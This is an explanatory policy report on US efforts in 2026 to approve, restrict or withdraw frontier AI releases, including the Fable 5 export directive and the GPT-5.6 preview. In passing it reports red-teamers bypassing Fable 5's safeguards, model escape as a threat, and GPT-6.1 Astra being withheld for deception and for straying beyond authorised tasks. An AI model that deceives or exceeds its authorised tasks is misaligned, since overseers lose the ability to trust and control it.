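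Judging by its title, the AI Kill Switch Act is about shutting down AI systems that are already running rather than approving their release. A legal duty to have a kill switch, or an official power to order its use, would leave release lawful and would not affect copies of the weights on other people's machines. The important details in such a bill are who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, and whether the developer has to demonstrate the switch before launch. The bill would require formal approval only if it forbade launch until officials accepted that demonstration.

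The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is at the strict end of these proposals. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

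A ban goes further than an approval requirement because no application can succeed. Whether it would cover models already on sale depends on how broadly the "precursor" traits are defined, which is the complaint in Reason's headline.

### What an approval system might look like

None of these bills describes a full approval process, but Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe: A Schematic for Approval Regulation of Frontier AI* (2024) does. It defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a company may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, unless a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

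The scheme would cover only the largest AI projects. A developer would need one approval before a large training run and another before deployment. The regulator would start examining the project before training and keep monitoring the model after release.

The first gate exists because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Thieves can steal the weights, the company's staff can misuse the model, or the model can escape from a test environment. A rule that applied only at general release would come too late to prevent these harms. But at the first gate there is no model to test, so the regulator has to judge plans and predictions, including the developer's security and how the developer will respond if the model is more capable than expected.

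Salvador names five difficulties. Developers might deploy models without permission. Regulators would have to specify what makes a model ready for deployment, test it with experiments they can trust, screen out harmless projects early, and keep the burden of the process low. Specifying readiness and running trustworthy experiments are scientific problems that no statute can solve by itself. The other three difficulties depend more on enforcement, thresholds and staffing.

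Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an AI agency modelled on aviation regulation. If that agency could withhold certificates as the aviation regulator can, developers would need its approval before release. Under the draft bill Anthropic circulated, the government would instead need a judge's agreement to stop a release. This difference is a reason to read a bill's text rather than rely on its sponsor's comparison.

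Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has instead suggested an industry body modelled on financial self-regulation. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Such a body for AI could probably pay engineers better than a ministry can and revise its tests faster.

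FINRA can enforce its rules because the law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. A private AI body that developers could leave would have much less power. Even if membership were compulsory, the body might license developers rather than approve each model, just as FINRA admits firms but doesn't vet every trade. Whether members could keep out a rival or go easy on one another would depend on how closely the government supervised the body.

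### Whether approval is a good idea

The main argument for approval is that it makes the developer produce evidence before anyone gets hurt. The developer knows the most about the model and controls access to it, so it can produce that evidence more cheaply than anyone else. Lawsuits come only after the harm, and a company may not be able to pay for the damage from a major attack on hospitals or power stations. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so a government power that applies only after release may come too late.

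Requiring approval would also put cautious developers at less of a disadvantage. At present, a developer that delays a launch to fix a problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the law required approval, both would have to wait. In a comment that Duball quotes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that reducing the harm requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions.

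Opponents can reply that regulators don't know how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Trump made roughly this argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that it is very hard for anybody to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Suppose 100 models apply for approval and ten are dangerous. A test catches eight of the ten but wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless ones. The regulator refuses 17 models, more than half of them by mistake, and two dangerous models go on sale with an official certificate.

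Those errors would also occur under a voluntary system, where the same test would flag the same 17 models but the developers could release all of them. A regulator could also ask for something easier to check than complete safety, such as secure storage of the weights or filters that withstand a set number of hours of expert attack. Still, an approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. This seems the hardest objection to answer, and it is a reason to prefer narrow pass marks for a few severe dangers over a general finding that a model is "safe".

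Delay is also harmful. A three-month review could last longer than a model stays among the best, which would hurt the developer's sales. It would also hold back people who could use the model to find and repair software flaws. Giving these defenders early access during the review would partly help. A law can also set a deadline for the review and exempt small updates to a model that has already passed. It then has to specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the model is approved by default, an overloaded agency will approve models it has not examined. If it is refused by default, the agency's backlog will block releases.

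An agency with few staff would make both problems worse. CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director, and could not run an approval system in its present state. Supporters can point out that very few companies train frontier models, so the agency would have few applicants, and that fees from those companies could pay for experts. But an agency that depends on applicants' fees may hesitate to reject them. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the same fee whether the agency approves or rejects an application.

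Smaller companies have reason to worry about whether they can afford the approval process. Google can assign a team of lawyers to an application, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for an answer. Large developers are also helping to write the proposals, as the texts from OpenAI and Anthropic show. A threshold can protect most small firms, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers show how duties can grow with a company's size. But a small company can still have a very dangerous model, so an exemption should probably depend on what the model can do as well as on who made it. Complaints about the secret framework under Executive Order 14409 suggest that published criteria would help too.

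Finally, a national law doesn't bind a developer in another country. If Chinese open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, as UK AISI estimated, then an American refusal to approve a model might delay public access to a given ability by less than a year, because anyone could then download a foreign model that has it. If the review slowed American companies enough, foreign ones might catch up.

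A country can ban the sale of unapproved foreign models in its own market, as China and the EU already do with some AI products, but it can't easily stop people from downloading files. Supporters of an approval rule therefore have to argue that even a delay of months is useful. Banks and hospitals can use that time to patch their systems, and as long as the most capable models come from a few American companies, an American rule would reach the models that matter first. That argument weakens as foreign models catch up, and achieving the same delay would then take an international agreement.

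On balance, the case for requiring approval is much stronger for a small class of models than for AI in general. It is strongest when a model is close to posing a severe, measurable danger and its developer plans to publish the weights. For a closed model that the company can switch off within minutes, reporting requirements and a government power to order withdrawal quickly would provide much of the same protection with less delay. In the United States, any licensing law would also have to survive constitutional objections.

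### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House chose a different course on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* after a meeting in Washington. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so both names appear in the news. The six companies do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

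Each company promises four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and whether models break into systems on their own.
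2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

News reports said the companies "must" do these things. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company could ignore it without breaking any law, and no authority has to approve a release beforehand. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive customers, including about their own safety promises.

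The accord is closest to self-certification with an outside check. Its third layer could still be valuable, since an auditor inside the company may see problems that a government tester with a week's access would miss. But the company chooses and hires the auditor, who examines the company's controls and could find that they all worked as designed without judging whether the latest model was too dangerous to sell.

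The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies to set some, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. The White House published the results that evening in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in the Jerusalem Post, carried Reuters' account of the statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines.

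By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a softer promise than the others. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

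Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. That may make sense if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then partly be judging their own work. Neither the hiring nor the audit has to come before a launch, so a company could meet every December and January deadline while releasing several new models that no auditor had examined.

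Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters after the September meeting that the accord was "a start", and its text leaves room for Congress to turn the promises into law. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose. If Congress wrote all four layers into a statute, auditing would become compulsory. The statute would require approval only if it also barred models from going on sale until an authority had accepted the audit.

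## Checking the official description against what happened in 2026

The White House says it does not approve AI releases, and it disclaimed any new licensing power in its executive order of 2 June. Later that month, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and OpenAI replaced a planned public launch with a preview for about 20 companies because officials asked it to. Readers can check the official description by putting such events in order and identifying who made each decision.

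The most informative cases are those in which a company wanted to do one thing and did another. A limited preview is no sign of pressure if the developer had always planned one. The source also matters, because the companies and the government have described some of these events in writing, but many of the disputed points come from unnamed people talking to reporters.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

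On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5 uses separate AI systems called *classifiers* to look for misuse and pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, the company lifted the safeguards against hacking.

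The government had already tested Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, though Anthropic acknowledged at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's review of Fable had found no significant concerns.

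According to the newspaper's sources, administration officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, citing an undefined national security concern. Anthropic asked for more information. At 5:21 p.m., about two and a half hours after the deadline, it received an *export-control directive*, a binding order restricting who may receive a technology.

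The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. As CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Saying only that "the government banned Fable 5" or "Anthropic withdrew Fable 5" is incomplete, because the shutdown resulted from both the order and the company's choice of how to comply.

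The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code.

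Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government gave Anthropic no specifics in its letter, so outsiders have mostly heard the company's side of the technical argument.

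Access came back in two steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, roughly 100 according to Quartz (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original ban had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, and they had to wait longer. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models by letter, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. (Quartz wrote on 20 July that Fable 5 "remains restricted", almost three weeks after it had returned, which is a good reason to check such claims against the company's own notices.)

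It is less clear whether Anthropic had to accept conditions to get its models back. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

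Anthropic lists four commitments in its account:

- to give designated officials earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

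Anthropic describes these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and doesn't call them a condition for lifting the controls. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier is unlikely to have been the only reason for lifting the ban.

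In this report's terms, the directive was a binding restriction after release, under a law separate from the June order. It was not approval before release, because Anthropic had not needed anyone's permission to release the models on 9 June. But for the next 18 days it needed the government's permission to bring them back for foreign users, and Anthropic calls the 26 June step the government's "approval". Once officials have used a power to withdraw a product, that power works much like an approval power, because the company can't put the product back on the market until they agree.

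### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to require approval for each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 of them.

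The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick that week. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

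The preview began on 26 June. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The company said it was complying with the request because that was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

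Accounts of how customers got access don't quite match. OpenAI said in its announcement that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". According to Quartz (2026), Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. In a WIRED article, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said that the company sent the government a list and got feedback, but they could not explain how the White House made its decisions.

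The differences matter because sharing a list only notifies officials, while approving each customer gives them a veto. Altman's memo is probably the best guide to how OpenAI understood the arrangement, since he had less reason to be diplomatic with his own staff. It would help to know whether officials ever removed a customer from the list, and whether OpenAI served that customer anyway.

In a story dated 8 July, Axios reported that the go-ahead came on Tuesday 7 July. A source said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after further meetings and testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. That night the company announced a public launch for Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

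A White House official disputed the story, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, reported that OpenAI itself, not only an unnamed source, said it had received a green light from US government leadership. Altman said his company had made "many changes" during its discussions with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, but didn't say what they were.

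The official was right that OpenAI could legally have launched on 26 June without permission. "Granted" is harder to accept, because the company had planned an open launch for that day, held it back when officials asked, and went ahead after what it called a green light. The preview is best described as early access for a small group while the government tested the model. The government requested this arrangement, and officials had some say over who was included. A headline saying that the US "approved" GPT-5.6 misleads readers about the law, and one that calls the delay OpenAI's own decision omits the government's request.

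### The dispute over partner lists

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House would start deciding which companies could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC had two sources, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The government would reportedly have to explicitly approve the lists of companies with access through Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. One source said that Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these approvals.

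The White House replied that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. That statement alone doesn't address the report, which was about partners, because a government could leave every release date to the company and still approve each organisation that gets the model early. Quartz carried a longer version of the reply, in which the official said that timing and scope rest entirely with the companies. "Scope" presumably covers who receives a model, so the longer reply does deny the report, though it repeats what the White House had told Axios about GPT-5.6 the week before.

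Officials had already influenced at least two lists by then, for the GPT-5.6 preview and for the return of Mythos 5. CNBC's story went further and described a permanent system for all new models. The public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't support that claim. In them, Gold Eagle checks and ranks software flaws and has no role in admitting customers. The June order, however, does give the government a part in choosing trusted partners.

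The later evidence is mixed. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, but the companies themselves decide who joins Anthropic's October programme and OpenAI's Daybreak. Officials could still be checking the names privately.

The uncertainty is a problem for companies that want to be trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership may be one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and described widespread confusion about it outside the administration. After the August meeting on the voluntary framework, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know who was on the list of partners. A hospital that OpenAI turns down can ask OpenAI why, but if officials made the decision, the hospital may not know whom to ask.

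### The three cases and the ten questions

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Partner lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is release lawful without a yes? | Yes on 9 June. From 12 to 30 June, access for foreign nationals needed the government's permission. | Yes | Yes; the claim concerns who gets a model early. |
| What does refusal cost? | Disobeying the directive would break the law. | No legal penalty, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. | Unclear |
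| What is the legal basis? | Export controls | A request | The June order provides for joint selection; approval rests on CNBC's report. |
| What is the access for? | Testing before launch; the directive then cut off access. | Testing by the government and early use by partners | Mainly cyber defence |
| Who receives the model? | The public got Fable 5 and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, until Anthropic switched off both. | About 20 companies at first, then the public | Companies chosen by the developer, with a disputed government role |
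| Is there a pass mark? | The directive gave none. | None stated | None stated |
| Who has to prove what? | In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy the government before the models could return. | In practice, OpenAI had to deal with officials' concerns. | Unclear |
| What does silence mean? | The ban continues. | OpenAI may launch, but it chose to wait. | Unclear |
| What document comes out? | A directive, then a letter lifting it | A reported "green light", which the White House denies giving | The White House says that it gives no approvals. |
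| Can anyone appeal? | That depends on export-control law. | There is no formal decision to appeal. | There is no acknowledged decision to appeal. |

Only the first case, Anthropic's, involved a binding order, but it is also the most clearly documented. Anthropic knew when the restriction began, whom it covered and when it ended. OpenAI had more legal freedom but was less sure what it had to do to launch.

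### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the United States now has de facto licensing. He accepts that no single step created such a system, but argues that the steps together amount to one.

Conner writes that a licensing authority sets the standards for a product and decides who may have it early and when it may go on sale. By August the administration had done all three for frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. It had written a framework that it wouldn't publish, dealt with OpenAI over its first customers, and reportedly given the go-ahead for GPT-5.6.

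Ten days after the June order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's best models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit its launch. Conner is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and sees the controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. On this view, a programme is voluntary only in name if the government punishes companies that don't comply and presses others to join.

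According to the Inquirer's timeline, officials asked Anthropic on 12 June to pull its models and issued a binding order that afternoon when it hadn't done so by the deadline. Any developer that read about this could reasonably conclude that refusing the next request might also lead to an order.

Conner's last point is that officials could abuse secret rules. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over whether the department could designate the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump had signed an order against "woke AI". Officials could, for example, demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. They could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model while letting through a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents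 these cases as hypothetical. They support publishing the rules and letting courts review decisions, even if officials have so far acted in good faith.

The paper acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It recommends that Congress hold hearings and write a law letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic takes a similar position, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

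Other critics don't share the think tank's politics. Three days after the directive, Insurance Journal (2026) carried a report saying that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime its own order disclaimed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in July that the United States would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules. Some investors mainly wanted stable rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained of "a moving target" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

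### The reply

Defenders of the administration can point out that the law did not require OpenAI to get anyone's permission to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have declined the request, and the government would then have had to find a legal power that applied or back down.

They can also point out that OpenAI agreed. The company called its cooperation part of an "ongoing engagement" with the government and, according to Fortune (2026), described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain the relationship. The delay lasted less than two weeks, and Altman said afterwards that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

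Finally, the security concerns were specific. The directive followed a report about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it did not cover Anthropic's other models. The source told Axios that the government stepped in on GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, which few models did. Officials also did not yet have the framework that the June order had called for, which wasn't due until August. On this account, they were improvising for a few weeks in response to two unusually dangerous products.

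The legal point is correct, but it doesn't answer a claim about what happens in practice. Each of the other two points fits one company better than the other. OpenAI agreed, but Anthropic disputed the directive and had to obey it. The concern about Fable 5 was specific, though apparently minor if weaker models could do the same things. With GPT-5.6, the stated reason was the model's general level of ability. A rule that officials must look at every model above a certain level of ability before its launch works roughly like a licensing threshold, even if very few models reach it.

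The critics' account fits June and early July better than the official description does. Two leading developers had to satisfy officials before they could sell their best model freely, and both said so in public. It is much less certain that those weeks produced a lasting system, though Altman seemed to expect one. In the same interview, he predicted that "our next time through, our next model" would go more smoothly.

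### What would settle it

The government's response to a single refusal would be better evidence of whether developers need its consent than any number of agreements. Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a highly capable model for 30 days, and the developer refuses and releases it on schedule. If nothing happens to the company in the following months, developers can evidently release without consent, and the claim of de facto licensing is much weaker. If the company promptly receives an export order, or loses federal contracts for no other good reason, the claim is probably right.

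Anthropic's experience on 12 June is the closest thing to such a test, but an imperfect one. Officials wanted the company to withdraw a model already on sale, and it asked for an explanation instead of refusing outright. Its existing fight with the Defense Department may also have put it in a weaker position than OpenAI, so the administration might not have treated OpenAI the same way.

When a company complies, outsiders can't tell whether it agreed with the request or was afraid to refuse. Delays cost money, so if companies could refuse without consequences, one might expect at least one to have done so by now. But companies may simply find most requests reasonable, and none would want to have ignored a warning if its model then caused serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital.

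Documents could settle the matter sooner. An email in which an official mentioned export controls while asking for a delay would be strong evidence of coercion. The August framework may specify what happens if a developer launches before a review is over. If it states that there are no consequences, publishing it would help the administration's case. A record showing that the company admitted a partner despite officials' objections would also count against the critics.

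Some launches without government review don't test the official description. If a model is too weak to interest officials, its developer has no request to refuse. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July without waiting for American testers, but the administration has far less power over a company in Beijing than over one in San Francisco.

### The releases from August to December

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was the first chance to see whether the June arrangement would become routine. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. No earlier model, including GPT-5.6, had done so. At that level, a model with the right tools can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

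Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that a phased rollout began two days later. Business customers got access first, according to Compton (2026) in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Jungco (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* that the model was spreading across ChatGPT by 14 September. The expansion from the first customers to the wider public took about as long as the release of GPT-5.6.

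A phased release doesn't by itself show who chose the phases. OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for the GPT-5.6 preview, but a company may also release a model in stages because it is short of computing power or wants to watch for misuse among customers it knows. Officials very likely saw Astra early, given their stated policy of reviewing every new frontier model before the British did, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI waited for an answer.

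If officials stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its hacking ability, they had at least as much reason to be concerned about Astra. The launch dates fit either a lighter review of Astra or an equally strict one that both sides, as Altman had predicted, had learned to get through quietly.

Anthropic's releases raise a similar difficulty. In June, the company promised that officials could test its most advanced models, and the safeguards on them, before broad release. The promise covers access and testing but doesn't commit Anthropic to wait for approval. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it was selling the latest Fable model to individual subscribers, businesses and developers, with no sign of the nationality rule that had taken Fable 5 offline.

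General availability shows only that nothing was blocking a model on the day it went on sale, not whether officials had cleared it, tested it without affecting the release date, or never seen it. The same is true of Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were all public by early December. None of these releases counts as the missing example of a developer refusing unless someone shows that officials asked for a delay and the developer said no.

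In late September, OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) covered the decision on 29 September. A day earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

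OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-6.1, set the pass mark and could have reversed its decision to withhold the model at any time. For customers waiting for it, the result was the same as if a regulator had refused it. Officials might have pressed OpenAI in private, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason, because OpenAI had said publicly in June that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request and could have said so again.

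## Finding the legal authority and its limits

A government instruction binds a developer only if some law gives officials the power to issue it. OpenAI could legally have refused the June request to limit GPT-5.6, but Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The first place to look for the legal source is the document that officials sent or signed, which may cite the U.S. Code or the Code of Federal Regulations. The cited provision is worth reading too, because it may allow less than the officials are demanding. A document that cites no statute or regulation is probably a request, an agreement or an instruction to other officials.

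| Legal source | Whom it binds | What it permits | Can officials use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The companies that signed | The testing or access they agreed to | Only if the developer promised to wait |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | Directing how agencies use the powers they have | Not by itself |
| Export-control law | Exporters of controlled items, or one company that gets a letter | Requiring a licence before foreigners get an item | On paper, only for foreigners |
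| Defense Production Act | Companies in the United States | Demanding information and putting government orders first | The 2023 AI order used it only for reports |
| Procurement law | Companies that sell to the government, and their suppliers | Setting contract terms and excluding suppliers | No, it covers only government work |
| New statute | Whomever Congress names | Anything the Constitution allows | Yes, if Congress grants that power |

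### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to direct how the Commerce Department uses its powers, but not to give it powers that Congress has withheld. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. An order requiring developers to get government consent before releasing a model would have the same problem unless a statute supported it. Executive Order 14409 imposes no such requirement, and section 3(c) expressly disclaims one.

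The statute an agency cites may be too vague to authorize what it wants to do. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could require approval of AI models.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, bound companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry, among other things. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that developers of major AI systems would have to share vital information with the Commerce Department, including their safety test results. Companies did not yet have to meet a common standard on those tests.

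The order required developers to report their test results, and a developer that had done so could release its model whatever the results showed. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, seemed to describe an approval requirement when he told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that he discarded a tool for finding the kind of risk that alarmed his own officials in 2026. A future president could try using the Defense Production Act again, but much of it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

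### How a directive to one company works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule that adds it to a list. It can also use an *"is informed" letter* to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports.

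Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it published broader rules. The chip designer Nvidia received such letters in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

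The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS can send a letter without their formal agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models to foreign nationals, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend all foreign access. The directive was formally a licensing requirement, but in practice it worked as a ban because Anthropic could hardly apply for licences for a worldwide public that it couldn't sort by nationality.

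### The legal basis of the June directive

For four days, outsiders had to guess which law the government was using. Just Security thought it was probably the 2018 act, and pointed to BIS's power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June did rely on that act, but on different provisions.

Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, BIS can require a licence when an export might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A separate provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

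The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for the directive. Lutnick's restriction covered a nurse in Norway as well as a Russian spy agency, and he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could interest foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for using this rule against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

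The emerging-technology provision is broader, but it may require the interagency and public notice process set out in the same section of the statute. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

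The facts behind the directive are less certain than the citations. Most accounts start with the Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* adds a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Others think the directive continued Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon.

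In the only detailed official answer, Kessler said BIS had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. This is awkward for the government because Commerce had reportedly found no significant concerns when it reviewed Fable before the launch. Either the Amazon research changed the assessment or different officials interpreted the evidence differently, and the department hasn't published anything that shows which.

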